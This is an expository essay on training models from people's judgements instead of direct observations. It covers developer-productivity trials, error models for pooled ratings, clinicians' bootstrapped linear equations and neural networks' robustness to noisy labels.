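# Training models on people's judgements instead of direct observations

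## Reports, observations and the parts of a rater's error

Many machine-learning models learn from people's judgements of something because nobody has measured the thing itself. A radiologist marks a scan as suspicious, or a contractor picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a model is then trained to predict what such a person would say about the next case. The training data contain people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. How those mistakes affect the model is an old question in statistics and psychology, and it now matters to every company that trains chatbots on hired workers' judgements.

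A *report* is a person's stated judgement of a quantity, category or preference, used as training data. An *observation* is a direct measurement or check, such as a lab result or the result of running a program's tests. The *target* is the true quantity or answer that the model's builders want it to predict. A *rater* is a person who supplies reports, and a *label* is the value attached to a training example, whether a report or an observation.

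### Software developers and the clock

People's reports of an effect can differ from the observed effect even in sign. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in software projects they already worked on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Across 246 tasks, the work took 19% longer when they could use AI.

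Outside experts made worse forecasts than the developers. METR offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate forecasts, and they predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers were also working in large, mature code bases that they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the result to other settings. The main figure rests on the minutes that developers wrote down for each task. On a subset with screen recordings, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the written minutes gave 24%, so the developers knew quite well how long a task had taken them. They misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition (with or without AI), which nobody had observed. Their forecasts also correlated with the length of tasks, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59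 without. A model fitted to these developers' beliefs would learn to tell long tasks from short ones, but would get the effect of AI backwards.

The 2025 figure no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten returning developers (interval: 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new ones (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, chiefly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but cannot tell by how much.

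METR has meanwhile gone back to asking people. In its survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median answer was 3 for how many times faster AI made them, and between 1.4 and 2 for how many times more valuable it made their work. The same respondents put the value gain for March 2025, in the middle of the first trial, at 1.3 times. This does not contradict the trial, because the people and the question were different, but METR cites the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points as a reason for caution. In its newest work, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants do the same programming task. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 model needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This does not measure how either model compares with no AI.

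### Why reports stand in for observations

Despite this record, people still train models and make decisions on reports, usually because observation costs too much. METR calls trials "very expensive" and surveys cheap and broad, and the second trial suggests that trials are becoming more expensive because the people worth observing now object to working without AI. A company may also lack tests that are hard enough. METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that the company had judged whether Opus 4.6 could do the jobs of its entry-level researchers mainly from a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) thought that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and partly because of METR's own experience with such questions.

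In other cases the observation comes too late. A forecast of next year's national income can't be checked until next year, and a model may be needed before then. Some quantities can never be observed. Once a developer has done a task with AI, nobody can observe the same developer doing it for the first time without AI. Randomisation can estimate the average difference over many tasks, but not the difference for a single case. Sometimes people also dispute what would count as an observation, as with whether a joke is offensive, which no instrument can measure.

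### Facts, preferences and authority

When a target is disputed, it is unclear what a rater could be wrong about. The problem is sharpest in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that are rated highly by people, or in their place by a *reward model* trained on human comparisons to score answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may have in this process.

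Under what Coyne calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' wishes to cases the designers have no time to judge. If a rater and a designer disagree, the designer has no reason to defer to the rater. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened applicants for the rating work partly by how often the applicants agreed with them.

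Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something new. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find an answer offensive. Coyne places an Anthropic project here because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Under *authority*, a representative group of raters decides how the system should behave, much as a legislature would, and its decision counts because of who the members are.

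"Error" has a plain meaning only when a rater's report estimates a fact. Under the extension model, a rater can misread the designers and still be right about the world. A rater who gives an honest personal opinion in a community poll has made no mistake, however unusual the opinion. A group with authority can decide unwisely, but there is no correct answer to compare its decision with.

This changes how disagreement should be handled. Suppose 70 of 100 raters say yes. If the question was whether a chatbot gave the correct boiling point of ethanol, 30 people are wrong, and a majority vote rightly discards their answers. But if the question was whether the public finds a joke offensive, the 70% figure is the finding, and a majority vote loses it by recording only "yes". Coyne complains, with some justification, that instructions to raters seldom make clear which kind of question they are answering.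 InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which combines a matter of fact and at least one matter of taste in the same judgement.

### The error model

For estimates of fact, a simple sum describes what a rater hands in:

**report = target + shared error + individual bias + random error**

*Random error* varies from one judgement to the next, as when a tired rater misreads a number. *Individual bias* is one rater's consistent tendency, such as a strict teacher's low grades. *Shared error* is error that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item. In the 2025 trial, for example, developers, economists and machine-learning specialists all erred in the same direction, so asking another hundred of them would hardly have helped.

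The arithmetic shows why. Take n raters who judge one item independently of each other, apart from the error they share, and average their reports into a *pooled judgement*. The target and the shared error are the same in every report, so they pass into the average unchanged. Individual biases and random errors differ from rater to rater and scatter around zero. Call their combined variance σ². The average of n such deviations still has a mean of zero, and its variance is σ²/n. The expected squared error of the pooled judgement is therefore

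**(shared error)² + σ²/n**

Suppose the shared error is 5 units and the spread σ is 20, so the variance is 400. The last column gives the square root, which is in the original units.

| Raters averaged | Expected squared error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 + 400 = 425 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 25 + 40 = 65 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 25 + 0.4 = 25.4 | 5.04 |

The first ten raters remove most of the error that averaging can remove, leaving a total error of 8.1. Another 990 raters reduce the total to 5.04, and no number of raters brings it below 5.

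Averaging reduces error more when the answers come from different raters than when they all come from one. Suppose the spread of 20 consists of individual biases with a spread of 12 and random errors with a spread of 16 (144 + 256 = 400). Asking one rater the same question a hundred times reduces only the random error, so the typical error stays at about 13. Asking a hundred raters once each reduces both, and the typical error falls to 5.4.

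Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses nearly the same sum to model hiring panels and peer review, but divides shared error into a part common to everybody and a part common only to the people who happen to sit together, for example because the same school trained them. Whether an error counts as shared therefore depends on the pool. A habit common to one hospital's radiologists is shared error in a data set from that hospital, but it mostly averages out in a national one. In Arbuzov's example, a panel has twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging reduces their random error to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel looks much more reliable than a single judge. It is still almost as biased, because for removing bias the twelve are equivalent to about 1.1 independent people.

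A model fitted to reports does its own averaging. Suppose the fitting procedure looks for predictions with the smallest average squared distance from the reports, which is the common choice for numerical labels. Take all items that look alike to the model, and let m be the mean of the reports on them. For any prediction f, the average squared distance splits into two parts:

**(f − m)² + variance of the reports around m**

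The model cannot change the second part, so the best prediction is f = m, which under the error model is the target plus the shared error. A model flexible enough to follow any pattern will converge on m as the data grow. It does not need many reports on each item. Ten thousand scans with one report each are enough, because the model in effect pools the reports on similar scans. This is also the simplest reason why neural networks can tolerate a large amount of random error in their labels.

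In the worked example, the model ends up 5 units from the target, while its raters are typically 20.6 units away. This improvement depends on two conditions. First, the pool must contain many raters, because a model trained only on one person's labels converges on the target plus the shared error plus that person's bias. Second, the assignment of raters to items must follow no pattern. If strict teachers grade one school's essays and lenient teachers grade another's, a model that can tell the schools apart will learn to grade the first school's essays lower than equally good essays from the second.

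The reports alone cannot reveal the remaining 5 units of error, which the raters share. If every target were 5 units higher and the raters had no shared error, they would report the same numbers. Agreement between raters doesn't help either, because it would be the same whether the shared error were 0 or 50. Only an observation, or a rater from outside the pool, can reveal this error. The same argument applies to reward models, although they are fitted to comparisons between answers rather than to numbers. If most raters share a preference for the wrong answer, it looks just like a preference for the right one.

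### When the rater does not know

Raters working outside their field still have to fill in the form. They substitute something else for the knowledge they lack, and the consequences depend on what they substitute.

A rater's report may be a guess. Suppose that 40% of raters know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the other 60% toss a coin. Half of the guessers are right, so 70% of the reports are correct, and a majority vote among enough raters is almost always correct. The guesses add random error, which does little harm beyond the cost of collecting more reports.

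Raters may also share an error because they rely on the same rule of thumb. Prelec and colleagues (2017) gave the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which *Incorporating Surprisingly Popular Algorithm and Euclidean Distance-based Adaptive Topology into PSO* (2021) retells with illustrative percentages. About 80% of people know only that Philadelphia is large and famous, and say yes. The 20% who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Adding voters makes the wrong answer more certain, and a model fitted to the votes would give it a probability of 80%. Someone who saw only the reports from this case and the previous one, which split 70 to 30, would trust the Philadelphia vote more.

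The wording of a task can supply the rule of thumb. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) mentions the anchor effect. If one group hears the number 400 in passing and another hears 800 before guessing how many candies are in a jar, the two groups' average guesses differ widely. The members of each group share an error caused by a number that had nothing to do with the jar.

People who know little about a question tend to make both kinds of error at once. Reia and Fontanari studied five decades of forecasts of American national income, made by about 37 professional economists at a time. Forecasts for the current quarter were on average about three times more accurate than forecasts four quarters ahead, and they scattered about a quarter as much. So when the economists knew less, they disagreed more and their average was further from the truth. Wide disagreement is therefore a fair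 warning that the pooled judgement may be off too, but people can also agree closely on a wrong answer, as the Philadelphia vote shows.

Even guessing is more harmful than the coin-toss example suggests. A person with no idea who must pick a number from 0 to 100 will often pick one near the middle. If the item belongs at 95, that guess is too low, and other guessers will err in the same direction. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in RLHF data. It builds on Converse (1964), who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion to report. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two public data sets, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.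 Purely random error would have left the averages roughly unchanged, so the inconsistent raters were pulling the result in a particular direction, whether or not harmfulness is a matter of fact.

### Three senses of "outperform"

Claims that a model "beats humans" or "surpasses its teachers" often don't specify which humans. A model outperforms the raters when it is closer to the target than they are, but "the raters" can mean at least three things.

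The easiest benchmark to beat is the *typical rater*, someone drawn at random from the pool, and averaging the reports is enough to do it. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the error of the mean can never exceed the average individual error, which is the expected error of a randomly chosen participant. The pooled judgement's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the reports. This identity holds for any set of numbers, so it is not evidence that a crowd knows anything.

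The mean of several judgements can have a smaller squared error than the individual judgements have on average, yet be further from the target than most of them. If the target is 100, nine raters say 102 and a tenth says 200, the mean is 111.8. Its squared error is about 139, against an individual average of about 1,004, but nine of the ten raters were closer than the mean. Reia and Fontanari report a real case in which about 85% of individuals were more accurate than the crowd. In their economic data, the crowd was more accurate than most of its members in fewer than 70% of forecasts. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no shared error, the crowd was more accurate than most of its members nearly every time.

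The *best rater* is a harder standard to beat, especially when chosen in hindsight. Somebody in a group of 37 will nearly always have landed closer than the group's average, if only by luck, and Reia and Fontanari's crowds beat every member in fewer than 2% of forecasts. A fair comparison uses a rater identified as the best beforehand, or judges the same person over many items. Pooling does much better in such comparisons. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) concludes that a weighted average is almost always preferable to picking one member, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify the best member with certainty. The paper re-analyses an experiment in which people bet on sports after receiving information that increased their bias. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still closer than its individual members.

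The *pooled judgement*, the combined report of many raters, is the hardest of the three. In the worked example, the fitted model has an error of 5, compared with 20.6 for the typical rater and 5.4 for the pooled judgement of a hundred raters. It outperforms the hundred raters only because it was trained on more reports than they supplied, and it ties with the pooled judgement of an unlimited number of raters. A specialist who does not share the common mistake, and whose judgements spread by only 4 units, outperforms both the model and the crowd. If that specialist supplied one label in a thousand, the model will have learned almost nothing from those labels.

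A model can outperform even an unlimited pool of raters only if it has something that the average of their reports lacks. Some observations of the target would be enough. A lack of flexibility might also be enough, because a model that can only add up a few clues in fixed proportions cannot copy more complicated mistakes.

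## Clinicians and the equations fitted to their diagnoses

The simplest kind of model trained on a person's judgements multiplies each piece of information by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In his 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who in 1923 proposed using weighted sums to analyse how people judge corn. By the 1960s psychologists had noticed that the equation could be more accurate than the person whose judgements had gone into it.

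Researchers call the practice *judgmental bootstrapping*. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated method of resampling data.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

In the best-known test, *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg re-analysed data that Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each of the 861 psychiatric patients had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields eleven scores, most of them showing how closely a patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder. Each also had a clear diagnosis on record, either psychosis (roughly, a loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (emotional disturbance without that loss).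 About 47% were psychotic.

Meehl gave the profiles, without the diagnoses, to 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience, who rated each one on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. He had picked a task that should have been hard for an equation. Clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in the pattern of their scores, which a sum of the individual scores should have captured poorly.

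For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted-sum equation with eleven weights to that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how strongly the clinician's ratings and the equation's output correlated with the diagnoses. This correlation is 0 for useless ratings and rises as the ratings separate the two groups better.

| Source of the ranking | Correlation with the diagnoses |
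|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Equation fitted to one clinician (average) | 0.31 |
| Equation fitted to the pooled ratings | 0.33 |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate equation fitted to one clinician | 0.43 |
| Equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Of the 29 clinicians, 25 were less accurate than the equation fitted to their diagnoses. The equations' gains were small, 0.03 on average and 0.07 at most, but they persisted on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the weights to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the equation was more accurate than the clinician in 86% of comparisons. When he fitted them to only 86 profiles and tested them on 775, the equation was still more accurate in 72%.

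The equations outperformed the typical clinician but not the clinicians' pooled judgement. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave 0.35, and fitting an equation to that average lowered the figure to 0.33. A simple equation can't copy complicated mistakes or complicated insights, and here losing the insights had a slightly larger effect. However, pooling requires all 29 clinicians to rate every patient, while an equation requires their time only once. Goldberg therefore suggested fitting an equation to the pooled ratings where clinicians' time is scarce.

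One clinician's equation reached 0.43, well above the pool, but nobody could have identified it without knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg looked for another way to identify it, but how well an equation predicted a clinician's ratings was unrelated to that clinician's accuracy. Clinicians whose ratings resembled the pooled ratings had equations about as good as the pool, while those whose ratings differed had equations that were either much better or much worse.

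The comparison calls for some caution because a correlation ignores any error that shifts all ratings by the same amount. If every clinician had thought psychosis was twice as common as it was, none of these numbers would have changed.

The diagnoses are also a doubtful standard. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which presumably means that in the other four, the staff who made the diagnosis could have seen the MMPI profile. The average equation beat the average clinician by 0.10 in one of those three samples (42 patients) and by 0.02 in another (77 patients), but trailed by 0.07 in the third (181 patients). Weighting by the number of patients puts the clinicians about 0.02 ahead. Three hundred patients are too few to overturn the main result, but they make it look less secure than the 25 out of 29 suggests.

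### The lens model equation

Why should a copy be better than the original? Goldberg's answer uses a formula that psychologists developed in 1964 from Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person sees the truth only through a set of imperfect clues. It needs four quantities, all of them correlations:

- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the clues. It measures how far adding up the clues can predict the truth at all (the *e* stands for environment).
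- Rs is the correlation between the rater's reports and the weighted sum that best predicts those reports (*s* for subject).
- G is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is 1 if the rater weighs the clues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over: the part of the truth that the first cannot predict, and the part of the reports that the second cannot predict.

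The formula follows from splitting both the truth and the reports into a weighted sum and a remainder. Least-squares fitting guarantees that a remainder has no correlation with any of the clues, and so none with any weighted sum of them. Of the four products that make up the correlation between truth and reports, the two that pair a sum with a remainder therefore vanish. That leaves sum with sum and remainder with remainder:

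**rater's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)**

Replacing the rater with the fitted equation removes the remainder from the reports. Rs becomes 1, and the second term disappears:

**equation's accuracy = G·Re**

For a rater with G = 0.8, Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.8, the equation's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, whatever the value of C. If C is 0, the rater's own accuracy is 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the equation is better. If C is 0.3, the rater's departures from the weighted sum tend to be in the right direction. The second term then adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.13, which raises the rater's accuracy to 0.58, and the equation is worse. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.26.

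In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first term is therefore 0.24 and the second about 0.045, which add up to the clinicians' 0.28, apart from rounding. Switching to the equation raised the first term by 0.07 and removed the second. The clinicians did know something that the equation could not capture, but this knowledge improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

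Psychologists usually call Rs "consistency", which is a little misleading. A clinician who applied the same complicated rule to every patient would be perfectly consistent and still have an Rs below 1. What the equation discards can include random error, complicated rules that are wrong, complicated rules that are right, and any use of information missing from the list of clues. Discarding the first two is an improvement. Goldberg thought that most of what was discarded was random error, because earlier studies had found that such equations predict a clinician's ratings about as well as the clinician's own repeated ratings do.

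If a clinician gives one scale too much weight, the equation fitted to that clinician's judgements will too. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's (1965) warning that misconceptions common to several judges will carry over in the same way. Averaging the ratings of 29 clinicians raised Rs from 0.77 to 0.89, since random error cancels, but raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. Most of the misweighting must therefore have been common to the group, which in the error model is shared error in the use of the clues. This shared error explains why the equation fitted to the pooled ratings reached only 0.33, when the same eleven scores, with weights taken from the diagnoses, allowed 0.46.

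### Random weights do just as well

Robyn Dawes at first gave much the same explanation as Goldberg. He argued that people follow valid principles but follow them poorly, because of headaches, boredom or an unusually strong previous applicant, and that the equation extracts the principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew this explanation, writing "I was wrong". It had lacked a comparison with equations whose weights did not come from an expert.

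Dawes had a research assistant build the equations with random weights, 10,000 for each task. The assistant put all the clues on a common scale and set the sign of each one in advance, so that a higher value always pointed towards a higher outcome. The assistant drew the size of each weight at random from a normal distribution and removed any minus sign. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes reprinted them in 1979. All the entries are correlations with the true outcome, averaged where there were several raters or equations.

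| Task | Rater | Equation fitted to rater | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
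| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the second and third rows, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at Illinois from ten facts about each. In the fourth row, the "rater" is an admissions committee, and Dawes compared its ratings with the faculty's opinions of the students some years later. The last row comes from a laboratory experiment in which people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on their size, shape and greyness.

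Random weights did better than the experts' weights in three of the five tasks and slightly worse in the other two. Equal weights did better than the experts' in all five. In three tasks, equal weights also did better than weights fitted to real outcomes when Dawes and Corrigan tested the fitted weights on new cases. Ninety students were too few to estimate weights for ten clues reliably. Dawes says this takes 15 or 20 cases per clue.

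These results are less surprising given that two weighted sums of the same clues are very similar as long as the signs of their weights agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated clues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though each sum gives double weight to a different clue. If X and Y correlate with each other at 0.5, as test scores and school grades might, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93.

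Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, reaches the same conclusion by examining the effect of errors in the weights. With one clue, the share of variance lost by using the wrong weight is the square of the error. If the right weight is 0.9, any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 loses at most 1% of the variance. Equal weights also aren't estimated from data, so they can't reflect chance patterns in a particular sample. For Wainer's conclusion to apply, the direction of every clue must be known, and the clues should correlate positively with one another.

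The objection doesn't refute Goldberg's finding, but it undercuts much of the flattering explanation for it. If almost any weights with the right signs will do, the equation can outperform the clinician without having captured the clinician's fine judgement of how much each scale matters. Most of the gain comes from combining the scales in the same way for every patient.

One reply is that choosing the clues and their direction already takes expertise, and Dawes stresses that people's skill lies there. In a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors could identify features that predicted survival but could not combine them into a useful overall judgement. They coded a set of features on biopsy slides from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features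 did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression on the outcomes.

Goldberg's figures also suggest that the choice of clues matters more than the weights. An older formula, derived from known diagnoses, adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two others, all with equal weight. It reached 0.44, while equal weights on all eleven scores gave 0.34. But that formula's clues were chosen using the diagnoses, so its higher figure can't be credited to the clinicians.

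The experts' weights may also have carried some information. They did a little better than random weights in Goldberg's task and clearly better with the ellipses. In 1972 Dawes was "not quite yet willing" to give up the idea that an equation distils the essence of somebody's expertise. Fitting an equation to an expert's ratings is still useful when the person building it does not know whether each clue should raise or lower the prediction, because the ratings supply the signs, including any wrong ones.

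Dawes knew of one published exception to bootstrapping. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right and the equations fitted to their judgements got 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own equations. Goldberg pointed out that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, rescaled them, and fitted the equations again. This time 72% of the equations did better than the officers, so part of the advantage the officers seemed to have came from how the ratios were scaled. Dawes added that one of the ratios alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

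### Fifty years of further studies

Colin Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) was the first attempt at a general rule for when bootstrapping works. It combined the lens model equation with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping "will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". People could therefore use bootstrapping where they have no outcomes to check it against, which is where they would want to use it. The paper also compared the fitted equations with equal weights but did not establish when either is better.

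*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and the equations fitted to those judgements averaged 0.64. Average G was 0.81, Rs 0.80 and C only 0.05. The raters in these studies were better at weighing clues than Goldberg's clinicians, and the equations improved on the raters by more than Goldberg's did on his clinicians.

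About four-fifths of these tasks came from laboratories, which favours the equations because experimenters often generate the "truth" with a formula plus random noise. That leaves nothing beyond the weighted sum for a person to know, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was 0 where papers gave no value for it. C was larger among experts (0.17) than among novices (0.03), and larger when people had to find or infer the clues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Most professional work involves both expertise and finding or inferring clues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the equation had a smaller advantage when raters had more expertise or gathered their own clues, and a larger one when raters were inconsistent and the outcome was predictable.

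Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, tried to get closer to real decisions by excluding every study in which people received feedback or a chance to learn. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks. The equation was more accurate than the people in 42 of the tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but 0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10) over experts, the same as in Goldberg's study. In one study, though, both clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from the results of an inkblot test more accurately than their equations did, by 0.14 to 0.19.

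After correcting for measurement error and similar flaws, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average gain at 0.23, and the experts now seemed to benefit more than the novices. They consider the corrected figures more accurate. But the correction estimates what the gain would be with better measurements than the studies had, and someone deciding whether to replace a loan officer with an equation has to use the measurements available. The reversal between experts and novices also suggests that neither ordering is reliable, especially since the two analyses used somewhat different sets of tasks.

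In one study in the collection, two experts and two students forecast the next day's temperatures and rainfall, and in all four tasks the equations were exactly as accurate as the forecasters. The lens model equation allows two explanations. The forecasters may have combined their clues almost as consistently as an equation, or their knowledge beyond the weighted sum may have added as much accuracy as their inconsistency took away.

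## Handwritten digits and eye scans with unreliable labels

The equations fitted to clinicians' ratings could not copy a complicated mistake, because they could only add up eleven scores. A large neural network, a model with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, can memorise its whole training set, including the wrong labels. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) showed that such a network can still be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, at least when the errors are random.

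### Beating a simulated teacher

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, each with a correct label. Guan and colleagues trained a small network on 50,000 of them, tuned its settings on another 10,000 and tested it on the remaining 10,000. With correct training labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test images. The researchers then gave each training label a 50% chance of being changed to another digit at random, and the test error rose to only 2.29%. With an 80% chance, it rose to 8.23%.

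The researchers corrupted the labels only once, before training began. A network goes through its training images many times, so if they had drawn new labels for each pass, an image of a 4 would have had the label "4" more often than any other over the whole of training. The network could then have learned the correct label for each image separately, as if many raters had labelled it. With a single draw, a 4 that gets the label "7" keeps that label throughout training, and the network can only classify it correctly by combining the labels of similar images.

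The network clearly outperforms the typical rater here, since its simulated teacher is wrong 80% of the time. But it doesn't outperform the pooled judgement of many such teachers. If a thousand of them labelled the same image of a 4, about 200 would say "4" and about 89 would choose each wrong digit, so the most common label would almost always be correct.

### Why the correct digit wins

Suppose there are K classes, and a label is wrong with probability ε, with every wrong class equally likely. Among images of one class, the correct label then has a frequency of 1 − ε, and each wrong label has a frequency of ε/(K − 1). The correct label is the most common one as long as

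**1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), or equivalently ε < (K − 1)/K**

If errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong for ten digits, or 50% for two classes. When 80% of the digit labels are wrong, the correct one still accounts for 20% and each wrong one for only 8.9%, so a network that gives the most common label among similar images will give the correct one.

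Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added up to 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, at the highest noise level about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, only slightly more than the 10 for each wrong digit. Their best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network got 85% right with ten random labels for each correct one.

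They also proposed an explanation for this. A network learns through many small corrections to its weights, each averaged over a batch of images. Within a batch, the corrections from random labels roughly cancel, while those from the slightly more common correct labels add up. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made their networks more tolerant of wrong labels.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned the counting argument into a theorem that also covers ambiguous images. Let p be the probability that an image belongs to a certain class, and q the probability that it carries that class's label. Then

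**q = (1 − εK/(K − 1))·p + ε/(K − 1)**

Below the limit, the multiplier in front of p is positive, so the class with the highest p also has the highest q. With ten classes and 80% errors, the multiplier is 1/9, so the gaps between probabilities shrink to a ninth of their size but the order stays the same. For example, a scrawl that is a 4 with probability 70% and a 9 with probability 30% will be labelled "4" with probability 16.7%, "9" with probability 12.2%, and each of the other eight digits with probability 8.9%.

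The theorem applies to any *consistent* method, one whose estimates of q converge on the true values as the data grow. Such a method eventually reaches the lowest error achievable with correct labels, even if nobody knows the labels' error rate. Mathematicians had already proved that some kinds of neural network are consistent when trained in certain ways. The networks in Priebe and colleagues' experiments were not required to be consistent, but they also lost accuracy very slowly until the labels' error rate was close to the limit.

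A theorem about unlimited data guarantees nothing about 50,000 images, and it does not cover a network that has memorised its labels. Liu and colleagues (2020), whom Priebe and colleagues quote, found that correctly labelled examples dominate early in training and wrongly labelled ones dominate later. Stopping training early is therefore a common precaution.

### What a wrong label is worth

Random errors still have a cost, because the network needs more labels. Guan and colleagues estimated this cost from the *mutual information* between label and truth, which is the amount by which seeing the label reduces one's uncertainty about the true class. With K equally common classes and evenly spread errors it is

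**I = ln K + (1 − ε)·ln(1 − ε) + ε·ln(ε/(K − 1))**

For ten digits, the uncertainty before seeing any label is ln 10, or 2.30, and a correct label removes all of it. If half of the labels are wrong, the other two terms are −0.35 and −1.45, which leaves 0.51 as the information in each label. One correct label therefore carries as much information as 2.30/0.51, or 4.5, of these noisy labels. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the information in each falls to 0.044, and it takes about 52 of them to match one correct label.

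| Labels that are wrong | Frequency of the correct label | Frequency of each wrong label | Labels worth one correct label | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 4.5 | 2.29% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 52 | 8.23% |
| 85% | 15% | 9.4% | 188 | – |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | no number is enough | – |

The formula assumes that the network makes good use of the information it gets, so Guan and colleagues tested the formula. It implies that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong, are as useful as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results to training on the 60,000 unreliable ones.

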